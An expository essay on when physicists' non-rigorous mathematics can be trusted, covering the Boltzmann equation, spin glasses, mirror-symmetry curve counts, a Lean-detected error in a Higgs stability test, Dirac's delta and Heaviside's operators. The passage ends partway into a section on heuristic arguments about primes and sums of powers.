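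But Lanford's theorem covers only a fraction of the average time between collisions, which in ordinary air is a billionth of a second or less. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*. Lanford wrote the density as a series with one term for each possible history of collisions. Collisions that remove molecules from a given velocity largely cancel those that add them, but Lanford did not use this in his estimates. Without the cancellation, the problem is roughly that of solving f′ = f². If f starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, so the estimates fail even when the gas does nothing unusual.

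Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this limit in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). They divided time into short layers, expanded the collision histories within each, and tracked the dependence between spheres that carries over from one layer to the next. The difficult histories contain cycles, in which spheres with a shared past meet again. Each extra cycle multiplies the number of possible patterns by at most a power of |log ε|, where ε is the diameter of a sphere. The hard part was to prove that each cycle also multiplies a pattern's contribution by a positive power of ε. Powers of ε shrink faster than powers of |log ε| grow, so the cycles' contribution vanishes as ε tends to zero. The theorem holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution, but mathematicians can guarantee one for long times only in special settings.

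The three continued this work in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), named after Hilbert's 1900 call for a rigorous foundation for physics. The paper treats a gas in a box and derives the equations of fluid flow from Boltzmann's equation. It assumes smooth flow, which rules out shock waves.

### How far has anyone checked it?

Experts have checked the 2024 paper quite thoroughly. It was 200 pages long, and Quanta Magazine's *Amid Life’s Chaos, a Meticulous Mathematician Finds Stability* (2026) reports that other mathematicians took months to begin to digest it. Isabelle Gallagher, who had worked on the problem for years, said that she and her colleagues were "so lost and confused". Deng flew to Paris and spent a week explaining the argument to them. Gallagher, Bodineau and two other specialists have since written the exposition, which explains the main estimates and refers readers to the sections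 that prove them. Deng and his coauthors rewrote their paper, and in July 2026 the new version was due to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*. That month Deng received a Fields Medal, and the citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) mentions the derivation "for rarefied gases". This amounts to acceptance as a rigorous proof, which is a lower standard than a formal proof.

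There is less evidence for the paper on fluids. Scientific American's *Mathematicians Crack 125-Year-Old Problem, Unite Three Physics Theories* called the result a major stride "if their work withstands scrutiny", and in February 2026 Bodineau and colleagues still described the paper as a preprint. The medal citation doesn't mention fluid equations.

The philosopher of physics Shan Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it concerns real fluids. In the limit, the fraction of space that the spheres fill shrinks to zero, whereas the molecules of a liquid are packed together and attract one another. He is right about liquids, and Bodineau and colleagues agree that a derivation that does not assume low density is far from being understood. But air is also a fluid. Its molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space, and the equations of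 flow describe it well, so Gao goes too far in denying that the result concerns any real fluid.

The proof came 152 years after the equation and changed none of its terms. Engineers had been using the equation all along. The proof gives conditions under which the equation must hold, but these exclude many gases for which it seems to work, including those whose molecules attract one another at long range.

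### The magnet with less than one state

A spin glass is a magnetic alloy in which some pairs of atoms prefer to point the same way and others prefer to point in opposite ways, at random. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified version with N spins, each +1 or −1, in which every pair interacts with a random strength g. The energy is

H = −(1/√N) Σ g_ij σ_i σ_j

summed over all pairs. No arrangement satisfies every pair, and the question is how low the energy per spin can go when N is large.

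Physicists get the energy and entropy at a given temperature from log Z, where Z is a sum over all arrangements that gives more weight to those with low energy. Averaging log Z over the random strengths is hard. Averaging Zⁿ for a whole number n is much easier, since Zⁿ describes n copies of the magnet, called replicas. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick therefore used the replica trick:

average of log Z = limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

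The physicists computed the average for n = 1, 2, 3, … and then used the resulting formula near n = 0. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, points out the weak steps. One resembles Euler's gap, because a function's values at whole numbers don't determine its values in between. For instance, 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ + sin(πn) agree at every whole number, but their slopes at 0, which the trick depends on, are about 0.69 and 3.83. The physicists also exchanged the limits n → 0 and N → ∞ without justification, and they assumed that any two replicas resemble each other equally closely.

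Their lowest energy was −√(2/π), or about −0.798 per spin, which looks unremarkable. But their entropy at zero temperature was −1/(2π), or about −0.159 per spin. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that share the lowest energy, and there must be at least one, so it can't be negative. For 100 spins, an entropy of −15.9 would mean about a ten-millionth of one arrangement.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick pointed this out themselves in their first paper, according to *Mathematical aspects of mean field spin glass theory*. Their solution also disagreed with computer simulations. *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013) recounts that some physicists blamed the replica method's loose mathematics. That suspicion was reasonable, but in 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless showed that at low temperatures the solution is unstable to small departures from equal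 resemblance, so the error lay in that physical assumption.

In 1979 Giorgio Parisi used the same trick but assumed that the replicas divide into groups and the groups into subgroups. Replicas in the smaller groups resemble each other more closely. One level of grouping gives an energy of about −0.765 and an entropy still slightly below zero. With infinitely many levels, the energy is about −0.763 and the entropy falls to exactly zero at zero temperature.

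Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that the true free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy) is never below Parisi's value. He changed the model gradually into a simpler one whose free energy he could compute, and showed that the error along the way always has the same sign. In 2006, 27 years after Parisi's first paper on the problem, Michel Talagrand proved that the true free energy equals Parisi's value by showing that this error vanishes for large N. Neither proof justifies the n → 0 limit, so Parisi's derivation is, in a sense, still unproved.

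Guerra's method also showed that the original solution of Sherrington and Kirkpatrick is a correct lower bound. At high temperatures, the solution itself is correct. Some of Parisi's wider picture took longer still to prove. Dmitry Panchenko derived the tree-like grouping of the magnet's states in 2013. Mathematicians were still writing about the infinite hierarchy in 2026, in papers such as *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*.

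### Counting curves with string theory

The fourth case pitted physicists against mathematicians over a whole number. A quintic threefold is the set of solutions, in complex numbers, of an equation of degree five such as

x₀⁵ + x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ = 0

The quintic has three complex dimensions, because multiplying all the x's by the same number gives the same point. Geometers had long known that a typical quintic of this kind contains 2,875 straight lines. In 1986 Sheldon Katz found that it contains 609,250 conics, the curves of degree two, but nobody knew the number of curves of degree three.

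In 1991 Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes obtained all the numbers at once from string theory. They relied on mirror symmetry, the idea that strings moving on the quintic and strings moving on a quite different space, its mirror, behave identically. A hard calculation on the quintic becomes a manageable one on the mirror. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) gives the resulting series, whose coefficients encode the numbers of curves:

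5 + 2,875·q/(1 − q) + 609,250·2³·q²/(1 − q²) + 317,206,375·3³·q³/(1 − q³) + …

David Morrison noted in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds* that the first two counts agreed with the geometers'. The arithmetic provides a further check. When the series is multiplied out, the coefficient of q³ is 8,564,575,000. Subtracting 2,875 and dividing by 27 gives the number of cubics, and the result is a whole number, although nothing in the mirror calculation obviously guarantees this. A random wrong coefficient would pass this test about once in 27 tries.

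The weak step was mirror symmetry, which the physicists supported with physical arguments but had not proved. Two Norwegian geometers, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, counted the cubics by established methods, using a computer for the heavy algebra, and got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure. In the summer of 1991 they found a mistake in their program. The corrected program gave 317,206,375, which matched the physicists' figure.

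Alexander Givental in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau in 1997, proved the formula for every degree. Mathematicians first had to define precisely what the numbers were. Katz and Morrison (2022), in *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic*, describe them in current terms as values of Gromov–Witten or Gopakumar–Vafa invariants, which are carefully defined substitutes for a plain count of curves. The invariants equal the count in low degrees, but from degree 10 on they may differ from it because some curves contribute more than once. The physicists' numbers were therefore correct, but not all of them were plain counts of curves, as the physicists had described them.

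### An error that nobody had noticed

In 2026 a physicist's theorem failed when Joseph Tooby-Smith, of the University of Bath, tried to write its proof in Lean. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex fields, and a popular extension has two. The potential energy V of the fields must have a floor, or they could release energy without limit. A widely cited paper of 2006 by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a test for this. One can write

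V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where the positive number K measures the size of the fields, and k, a vector of length at most 1, describes how they are arranged. The test asks that for every k either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

Every arrangement that passes the test has its own floor, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) if J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive. But there are infinitely many arrangements, and their floors may get lower without limit. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, gives an example that passes the test everywhere, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². When k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t, the floor is −¼cot²(t/2), which is about −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01, so V has no floor. The physicists had assumed that separate bounds must have a common one, much as Riemann had assumed that a bound must be reached.

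The error probably matters little in practice, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the K² term, where the paper's conclusions still hold. But Tooby-Smith worries that the literature contains many more such errors. He had picked this paper because it was a standard reference, mathematical in style and unlikely to be wrong. It was also among the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalise, and he believes the error is the first non-trivial one found this way.

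It may, but we can't tell how many from one paper. Finding this error didn't strictly require a computer either, since anyone can check the example above with a pocket calculator. But Lean rejected the step, so somebody had to look at it closely for the first time in twenty years.

### What gave the errors away

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had more warning than most, because their solution gave an impossible entropy and disagreed with simulations. Within three years, a stability analysis showed which assumption to drop. If they had calculated only the energy, they would have had much less warning, since their value of −0.798 is within 5 per cent of the right one and violates no physical law. An impossible value can expose an error only if someone calculates a quantity with known limits.

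A conflict between two methods shows that something is wrong without showing what. With the cubics, the bug was in the established method. With Boltzmann, Loschmidt pointed out a real conflict, but it came from applying the independence assumption to a reversed gas, where that assumption fails. Boltzmann's equation was correct, and dropping it in 1876 because of this objection would have been a mistake.

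No one noticed a wrong number caused by Riemann's gap or the one in the Higgs paper. Weierstrass found Riemann's gap by asking whether the inference was valid in general, and Tooby-Smith found the other by trying to write down every step. Checking results misses such errors when people seldom calculate the cases that would reveal them.

### Can the record give a success rate?

Mathematicians also later made Heaviside's operators and Dirac's delta function rigorous. But a list of such successes doesn't give the chance that a new sketch is right, because proved sketches become named theorems, while abandoned ones stay in old papers that nobody cites. Suppose, using invented figures, that physicists publish 1,000 sketches, of which 600 are right. Mathematicians eventually prove 200 of the right ones. Of the 400 wrong ones, 390 disappear when somebody spots a problem or loses interest, and 10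 become famous mistakes. A historian who collects the known cases finds 200 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of about 95 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent.

Mathematicians also choose what to prove. Few would spend years on a formula they expected to be false, and by the time Guerra and Talagrand started on Parisi's, it had already passed the tests its predecessor had failed. The success of such attempts is therefore better evidence about sketches that have survived decades of checking than about new ones. Many correct sketches also go unproved because nobody needs a proof, which creates a bias in the other direction.

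It is unclear even how to count the successes and failures. The same trick produced both the 1975 spin-glass solution, which failed, and the 1979 solution, which succeeded, so the case could be counted either way. Dirichlet's principle became a theorem only after conditions were added. Poincaré could fairly have claimed both as sketches that turned into proofs, but anyone who had relied on the first version of either would sometimes have been wrong.

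The cases do support the weaker conclusions that a sketch can be right a century before anyone can prove it, and that agreement with independent results, such as Katz's count of conics, is a good reason to believe one. To measure how often sketches are right, someone would have to choose a sample of derivations in advance, try to formalise all of them, and report every outcome. The choice could not depend on how well known a derivation is or whether anyone suspects an error in it. Tooby-Smith did not suspect an error in the paper he chose, but he chose it partly because it was so widely used. Reporting every outcome may be the hardest part, because a formalisation that finds no error makes a much less interesting paper.

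## What entitles a physicist to use mathematics that is not well defined?

Euler, Riemann and Boltzmann skipped steps in their sketches, but it was clear what they were reasoning about. Physicists also calculate with objects that have no consistent definition. The best known is the delta function δ(x), which Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, popularized in a 1930 textbook. It describes something concentrated at a single point, such as the mass of a particle with no size. It is zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet the area under its graph is 1. No ordinary function has both properties, because a single point has no width and so adds no area.

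The delta function also breaks a basic rule of algebra. Since x is zero at the one place where δ is not, δ·x is zero. An example in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Multiplication of distributions* brings in 1/x as well:

(δ·x)·(1/x) = 0·(1/x) = 0

δ·(x·(1/x)) = δ·1 = δ

With ordinary numbers it doesn't matter which two factors we multiply first. In products involving δ it can matter, and a physicist who overlooks this can conclude that δ = 0 and, by comparing areas, that 1 = 0. *Rigour from rules* (2025) treats rigour in mathematical physics as a matter of definition as well as deduction. Dirac's δ lacked a definition, so more care with each step would not have been enough to make his calculations rigorous.

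### Heaviside's coil

Oliver Heaviside, an English electrical engineer, was using something like δ three decades before Dirac's book. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, works through one of his examples. A coil has resistance R and inductance L, which measures how strongly it opposes changes in the current. At time t = 0 someone connects a battery of voltage V. The current I then obeys

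V = RI + L·dI/dt

Heaviside wrote p for the operation d/dt, which turns the right side into (R + Lp)I. He then treated p as if it were a number, divided by R + Lp, and expanded the result as a series:

I = (V/R)·[(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …]

If p means "differentiate", 1/p should mean "integrate", and Heaviside took the integral from 0 to t. Integrating the constant 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2, and three times gives t³/6. The bracket becomes the familiar series for 1 − e^(−Rt/L), so

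I = (V/R)·(1 − e^(−Rt/L))

This is correct. With 20 volts, 10 ohms and an inductance of 1 henry, the current reaches 1.26 amperes after a tenth of a second and levels off at 2 amperes.

Dividing by an instruction to differentiate can also go wrong. An integral from 0 to t is always zero at t = 0, so Heaviside's formula starts the current from zero even if the coil already carries 5 amperes when someone connects the battery. He avoided this error by dealing almost entirely with circuits in which nothing happens before t = 0.

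His second problem was the order of operations. Take the step function, which is 0 before the switch closes and 1 afterwards. Integrating it and then differentiating gives the step function back. Differentiating first gives 0 everywhere except at the jump, and the integral of 0 is 0. But Heaviside's algebra required p and 1/p to cancel in either order. He therefore took the derivative of the step to be a spike whose integral is 1, which is the same as δ. He used the spike only in the algebra and removed it before reading off an answer.

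The Royal Society took the unprecedented step of sending Heaviside's work to referees and eventually refused to publish it. Yet McCullough-Benner knows of no credible challenge to any of Heaviside's physical results.

### What Schwartz allowed and what he ruled out

Dirac knew that δ was not a function. He used it only inside integrals, next to an ordinary continuous function f, where it obeys the rule

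∫ f(x)·δ(x − a) dx = f(a)

A physicist can replace every such integral with the number f(a), and δ disappears from the result. The mathematician John von Neumann still objected to an "improper function with self-contradictory properties", as Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) recount in *That Damned Equation*.

The French mathematician Laurent Schwartz supplied a definition in the 1940s. In his theory δ is a distribution, which is a rule that assigns a number to every test function φ. A test function has derivatives of every order and is zero outside some bounded interval. (The rule must also be linear and continuous.) The rule for δ is to assign φ(0). An ordinary function f becomes the rule that assigns ∫ f·φ. To differentiate a distribution, one applies it to −φ′ instead of φ, which for ordinary functions amounts to integration by parts. For the step function this gives

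−∫ φ′(x) dx, from 0 to ∞, = φ(0)

So the derivative of the step really is δ, as Heaviside had needed.

Schwartz could also multiply any distribution by a smooth function g by applying the distribution to g·φ. The product δ·x then assigns 0·φ(0) to every φ, so it is zero. The function 1/x also becomes a distribution if one leaves out a small interval centered on 0 and lets it shrink, and x times this distribution is 1. Each multiplication in the opening example is therefore legitimate, and both answers are right, but they need not agree.

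In 1954 Schwartz proved that this problem has no complete solution. If a product defined for all distributions is associative and obeys the usual product rule for derivatives, it can't agree with both Schwartz's derivatives and the ordinary product of continuous functions.

*Multiplication of Distributions* (Colombeau, 1990) uses a short calculation to show that the usual rules of calculus can give contradictory results for functions with jumps. Let Y be the step function, which takes only the values 0 and 1, and let δ be its derivative Y′. Then Y² = Y and Y³ = Y. Differentiating the first equation gives 2Y·Y′ = Y′, so Y·Y′ is half of δ. Differentiating the second gives 3Y²·Y′ = Y′, and since Y² = Y, the same product is a third of δ.

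Replacing the jump with a steep but continuous rise shows where the half and the third come from. Let A and B be two quantities that both go from 0 to 1 within a very short distance. The integral of A·B′ across the rise is 1/2 if A and B rise together, 1/3 if A = B², and 1 if A finishes rising before B starts. The product therefore depends on how each quantity rises, which the step function leaves out.

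When a projectile hits armour, the velocity and the stress in the metal jump at the same place, and the equations contain the product of the velocity and the slope of the stress, which is undefined there. Colombeau finds infinitely many solutions if the equations need only hold in a weak sense, which ignores what happens inside the jump, and no solution with a jump if they must all hold strictly. The undefined product was a sign that the equations lacked a physical fact, which Colombeau supplies. The jump, or shock, is only a few times wider than the distance between molecules, and inside it mass and momentum are still conserved, but the elastic law that relates stress to strain no longer holds. Requiring the conservation laws to hold strictly and the elastic law only weakly gives one definite answer. Colombeau reports that such answers agreed with experiments where data existed.

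### Letting experiment decide

Heaviside defended his methods by saying that he tested his results. He asked whether he should "refuse my dinner" because he did not fully understand digestion, and thought a physicist could likewise use unrigorous processes. On this view, the derivation is a way of finding a formula, and a flaw in it doesn't matter if the formula agrees with measurements.

This is a good defence for circuits on a bench, and physicists have also relied on it for much stranger mathematics. Richard Feynman's path integrals add up contributions from every possible history of a particle, and for a long time nobody could define the sum. Feynman nevertheless calculated the Lamb shift, a small displacement in the energy levels of hydrogen that experimenters can measure.

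Physicists can defend their use of ill-defined mathematics by testing its predictions, but this defence is only as strong as the tests. James Glimm, an applied mathematician, observed in 1994 that experimental data usually constrain speculation in physics tightly. But the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, which physicists wrote down in the 1960s to describe the quantum behaviour of space itself, has no satisfactory definition, and there is no realistic prospect of testing it by experiment. An engineer may also have to decide, before any such flood occurs, whether a finished dam would survive a flood larger than any on record. In such cases, the reliability of the derivation matters because no test of the conclusion is available.

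### Restricting the inferences

In *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?*, the philosopher Kevin Davey (2001) offers a different justification. He argues that physicists may use a concept without a rigorous definition if they restrict the arguments in which it appears, so that they never do the calculations that could lead to a contradiction. A mathematician normally accepts any valid inference from a true statement, but Dirac accepted inferences about δ inside an integral while refusing to draw conclusions from its value at a point.

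Davey argues that such a rule need not be an arbitrary ban on whatever has caused embarrassment so far, and that the way mathematics applies to physical reality can sometimes justify it. Dirac's rule is a good example.

No measurement shows that a real charge or mass is concentrated at a point, so δ can stand for a narrow rectangular bump around 0, with width w, height 1/w and area 1. The integral of f times the bump is the average of f over the width w. If f hardly varies over that distance, the average is close to f(0), whatever the exact width or shape of the bump. The integral of the bump's square, however, depends on both. For the rectangular bump it is 1/w, which is a thousand for w = 0.001 and a million for w = 0.000001, and a triangular bump of the same width and area gives a different value.

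So there is a physical reason to allow δ times a continuous function but forbid δ². Only δ² depends on details that the physicist has left out. Poincaré's argument from approximate measurement also required a result that doesn't depend on such details. The same rule applies to the armour problem, where both factors change abruptly at the same place.

Heaviside's restrictions were less principled. He often changed the order of his operations when it suited him, admitted that this was not always valid, and did not say when it was. "Reservations should be learnt by experience," he wrote. He thought it useless to state exact conditions even for his most important formula, which gave the current in a wide range of circuits and telegraph cables.

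McCullough-Benner defends this as reasonable, because Heaviside knew his methods were fallible and kept checking them against known results and his understanding of the circuits. That seems right for someone who can tolerate an occasional error. But a restriction learnt from experience protects people only after the first failure, whereas a physicist could use Dirac's rule to recognise a risky calculation before anyone had tried it.

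### What the symbols represent

Philosophers often explain applied mathematics as a kind of mapping. A mathematical structure, such as the number line, matches the structure of something physical, such as a rod, so conclusions about one carry over to the other. This explanation works poorly for δ as Dirac used it, because his requirements for δ contradict each other and no ordinary mathematical structure can satisfy them all.

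McCullough-Benner proposes that the mathematics and the physical system share a set of inferences. On his account, a mathematical representation consists of a physical meaning for some of the mathematical sentences, an initial description of the system, and a list of permitted inferences. Its only claims about the system are those that follow from the description by the permitted inferences. If the list leaves out the inferences that lead to a contradiction, the physicist's claims can be definite even though the mathematics behind them is inconsistent as a whole.

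The physical meaning also helped Heaviside decide what his symbols should mean. When he studied a very long telegraph cable, his method produced p^(1/2), an instruction to differentiate half a time. He was confident in the cable equations, so he assumed that the expression had to mean something. For a cable with capacitance S and resistance R per unit length, and no other complications, the current at the start is

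I = √(S/R)·p^(1/2)·V

Heaviside then calculated the same current a second way, starting with a cable of finite length and letting the length grow without limit. This gave V·√(S/(πRt)). The two results agree if the half-derivative of the step function is 1/√(πt), so he adopted that as its meaning. The French mathematician Sylvestre Lacroix had published the same formula by 1819. Heaviside admitted that he had no proof that every other method would give the same formula.

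This account describes very well how Heaviside worked, but it is incomplete as a justification. McCullough-Benner accepts that, on his view as on the mapping view, the supposition that the representation is accurate ultimately justifies the inferences. Choosing a physical interpretation doesn't make the representation accurate, so Heaviside still needed a reason to think that real cables obeyed his equations and that his permitted inferences would not lead to false conclusions. He found it in tests and independent calculations.

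### Expecting a rigorous version

Physicists can also borrow against the future and argue that their mathematics is acceptable because somebody will eventually make it rigorous. For Heaviside this turned out to be true. In 1916 Thomas Bromwich justified much of his method in a way that later became the standard Laplace transform. This replaces a function f(t) with

F(s) = ∫ f(t)·e^(−st) dt, from 0 to ∞

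The transform of df/dt is s·F(s) − f(0). If f starts at zero, differentiating f corresponds to multiplying F by s, which is an ordinary number, so dividing by it is legitimate. This explains why Heaviside could treat p as a number. It also explains why he restricted his method to circuits that start from rest, since the method leaves out f(0).

Bromwich continued to use Heaviside's method for everyday work, but only for results he could also have derived rigorously. Even Harold Jeffreys, a harsh critic of Heaviside's lack of rigour, wrote that the method often took one page where ordinary methods took five, and that people were less likely to make mistakes with it. A rigorous derivation that nobody can follow without making mistakes may be less reliable in practice than a loose one with a good check.

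Before 1916 nobody could know that Bromwich would succeed. Blum and colleagues point out that if later mathematics makes a physicist's work legitimate, the work's status depends on whether anyone takes up the problem and succeeds. They consider two explanations for the impressive record of physicists like Dirac. Such people may have an exceptional feel for what mathematicians can make rigorous, or everybody may forget the cases that failed. The second explanation is the same selection effect that makes it hard to calculate a success rate for sketches in general.

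Informal mathematics can't always be made rigorous. Dirac's δ has a rigorous version for the uses that Dirac permitted, but Schwartz's 1954 theorem shows that no rigorous version can let physicists multiply any two distributions and keep all the usual rules. Mathematicians can also prove a conclusion without justifying the method that led to it, as happened with the replica method for disordered magnets.

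Blum and colleagues prefer to say that physics has its own standard of rigour, by which a formula must be clear enough to think with and definite enough to calculate with. They apply this standard to the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, which has the form ĤΨ = 0, where Ψ is the quantum state of space and Ĥ comes from Einstein's theory of gravity. In quantum theory, multiplying quantities in a different order can change the result, and Einstein's theory doesn't fix the order. Other physicists had already come close to the equation. Bryce DeWitt chose an order and proposed an inner product, the rule that gives probabilities from states, which allowed him to do the first simple calculations about a quantum universe. John Wheeler supplied a picture of what the equation was about.

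On this view, that work is why the equation carries their names. This is a persuasive account of what physicists give each other credit for, but it does little to show whether the equation is true. A false equation can also yield definite numbers, and DeWitt himself later said that this one belonged in the dustbin of history.

### Quantum field theory with a shortest length

Quantum field theory, the theory behind modern particle physics, is the most successful use of mathematics with doubtful definitions. It produced infinite quantities from its start in the late 1920s, and Colombeau counts these among the products of distributions that have no obvious meaning. By 1947 physicists had learned to extract finite predictions through a procedure called renormalisation. Dirac, who had made such good use of δ, still considered the new manipulations ad hoc and prone to inconsistency.

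The philosophers David Wallace and Doreen Fraser disagree about what physicists are entitled to conclude from this theory. Wallace accepts the version particle physicists use. They avoid the infinities by introducing a cutoff, a length below which they don't trust the theory. Some unknown theory must take over at shorter distances, but renormalisation shows that its details affect larger distances almost entirely through a few numbers, such as masses and charges, that experimenters can measure. Wallace therefore thinks the cutoff theory is respectable physics as it stands.

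Fraser replies that the point of quantum field theory was to combine quantum mechanics with special relativity, and that a theory with a shortest length does not fully do so. She asks for a version built on explicit axioms, since that would show whether the two can be combined consistently and what a world that obeyed both would be like. In her view, successful predictions can't favour the version with a shortest length, because an axiomatic version could make the same predictions. Wallace's strongest reply is that nobody has an axiomatic version of the theory that particle physicists test. The known axiomatic theories mostly describe particles that don't interact, or worlds with fewer dimensions than ours.

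Wallace has the better case when the task is to predict the outcome of a collision in an accelerator, because the answer hardly depends on what the physicist has left out. Dirac was entitled to use δ inside an integral for the same reason. But this also supports Fraser on a different question. If large-scale results are almost the same whatever happens at very short distances, they are poor evidence about what happens there, so a physicist who wants to say what the world is fundamentally made of needs more than the predictions.

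### Labels for speculative mathematics

In 1993 the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried that physicists' habits were spreading into mathematics. They called work that relies on intuition and has no proof yet "theoretical mathematics", and compared proof in mathematics with experiment in physics. They proposed that authors should label such work clearly and that a large share of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof. Otherwise students might build on insecure results, and nobody would have much reason to prove a theorem that someone else had already claimed.

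In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), Michael Atiyah agreed that people should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments but found Jaffe and Quinn's tone authoritarian. He wrote that new fields need a "buccaneering style" at first. He recalled that W. V. D. Hodge's own proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty and that better analysts repaired it, yet Hodge rightly got the credit. Atiyah also listed results from physics that by then had rigorous proofs, including information about curves on spaces like the quintic, although nobody had yet proved the general formula. He may have meant the low degrees that geometers had already counted, but a student could easily have taken the whole formula for a theorem, which was just what Jaffe and Quinn feared.

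Armand Borel, a leading figure in algebra and topology, trusted mathematics to correct itself without new rules. But he granted that a lack of solid proofs had harmed Italian algebraic geometry, and thought it had probably also harmed the programme of William Thurston, whom Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised.

Thurston answered in an essay arguing that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, of which proofs are only one part, and that the reliability of mathematics comes largely from people who understand the ideas and check them against each other. Early in his career, he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and other mathematicians left the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people to think about the subject as he did.

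This works for people who can talk to the experts. The historian Jeremy Gray noted that those far from the main centres don't know how heavily insiders discount a claim. He also saw a limit to labelling, since an author who has made an honest mistake will label the result as proved, and a referee who shares the intuition may agree. In the 2006 paper on the Higgs potential, the stability test would have been labelled a theorem. A label usefully shows how certain the author is, but it can't reveal an error the author hasn't noticed.

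Glimm, who supported clear labels, added that work between two fields should meet the standards of both. By that rule, physicists can't excuse a bad derivation by citing a few experiments, and mathematicians can't excuse doubtful premises by citing a proof.

### When a computer contradicts a theorem

Rigorous results can also be hard to apply. The Mermin–Wagner theorem of 1966 concerns an infinite flat sheet of atoms, each with a spin that can turn freely in any direction and that interacts only with its near neighbours. Such a sheet has no overall magnetisation of its own at any temperature above absolute zero.

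A rough argument makes this plausible. If the spins turn gradually through half a circle across a region L atoms wide, neighbouring spins differ by an angle proportional to 1/L, and each pair adds an energy proportional to 1/L². The region contains about L² pairs, so the total energy of the twist does not depend on L. Heat can therefore keep producing twists of every size. In a solid block there are about L³ pairs, so the total energy grows with L and large twists become rare.

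Yet *Mathematical Rigor in Physics* (2022) reports that numerical results on models covered by the theorem often seem to violate it, and asks how physicists should decide what to believe. The theorem and the numerical results may both be correct, so physicists have to work out what each one describes.

Often the error comes from the method of calculation. A common shortcut replaces each atom's neighbours with their average, which removes the slow twists that destroy the magnetisation. If such a calculation predicts magnetism in the infinite sheet, the theorem shows that the shortcut produced it, and physicists should discard that conclusion. They may still use the method for quantities that the twists hardly affect.

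In other cases the calculation is right about a finite sheet. One example is a sheet whose spins turn only within its plane and interact with strength J, at temperature T in the same units. A standard low-temperature estimate, itself heuristic, is that the magnetisation, as a fraction of its maximum, falls as L^(−T/4πJ), where L is the width of the sheet in atoms. At T = J/2, a simulation 100 atoms wide would have about 83 per cent of full magnetisation, and one ten times wider would still have about 76 per cent. The theorem is correct, because the fraction does tend to zero as the sheet grows, but no computer could handle a sheet large enough to make that obvious.

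The theorem's conditions may also fail in the material. Atoms in a real crystal usually favour some directions over others, and stacked layers interact weakly. The model is then only an approximation, and a calculation that contradicts the theorem may happen to describe the material better than the model's exact solution would.

So an exact result proves what follows from its premises, but not that a given sample satisfies them. By the same estimate, a sheet thirty million atoms wide, about a centimetre, would keep roughly half of its full magnetisation. An engineer who applied the theorem to a real sheet, and put it next to an instrument that magnets disturb, would make a mistake that a rough simulation could have prevented.

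## When do heuristic arguments in mathematics give the right answer?

Number theory is a good place to test heuristic arguments because its questions have exact answers. A computer can count the primes below a billion, and mathematicians can sometimes prove what happens beyond any computer's reach. There is also no need to check whether a physical system, such as a magnet or a beam, fits the theory.

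Most of these arguments rest on the default assumption that two events are independent if nobody knows of a connection between them, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Anyone who later finds a connection has to revise the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this default the presumption of independence (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). Boltzmann relied on it when he multiplied the densities of colliding molecules.

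### Pairs of primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so if x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Adding these probabilities gives about 333,500 pairs below 100 million, but the true count is 440,312.

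The estimate is too low because x and x + 2 are connected. Both are odd half of the time, whereas independence would make it a quarter, so the estimate has to double. Both escape division by 3 only when x leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. In general, a prime p larger than 2 contributes the factor

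(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and gets closer to 1 as p grows. All the corrections together multiply the estimate by about 1.32, and the prediction becomes 440,368, which is off by 56.

The same default fails completely for x and x + 1. It predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, with probability 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty from chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

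### Sums of powers

Three similar-looking equations show how much this can matter. The first is a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in positive whole numbers, with a ≥ b. For each a, b can be any whole number from 1 to a, so the number of candidate sums is a, and they all lie between a⁴ and 2a⁴. Fourth powers near c⁴ are about 4c³ apart, so a random number of this size is a fourth power with probability a little below 1/(4a³). Multiplying this probability by the number of candidates gives about 0.2/a² expected solutions for each a.

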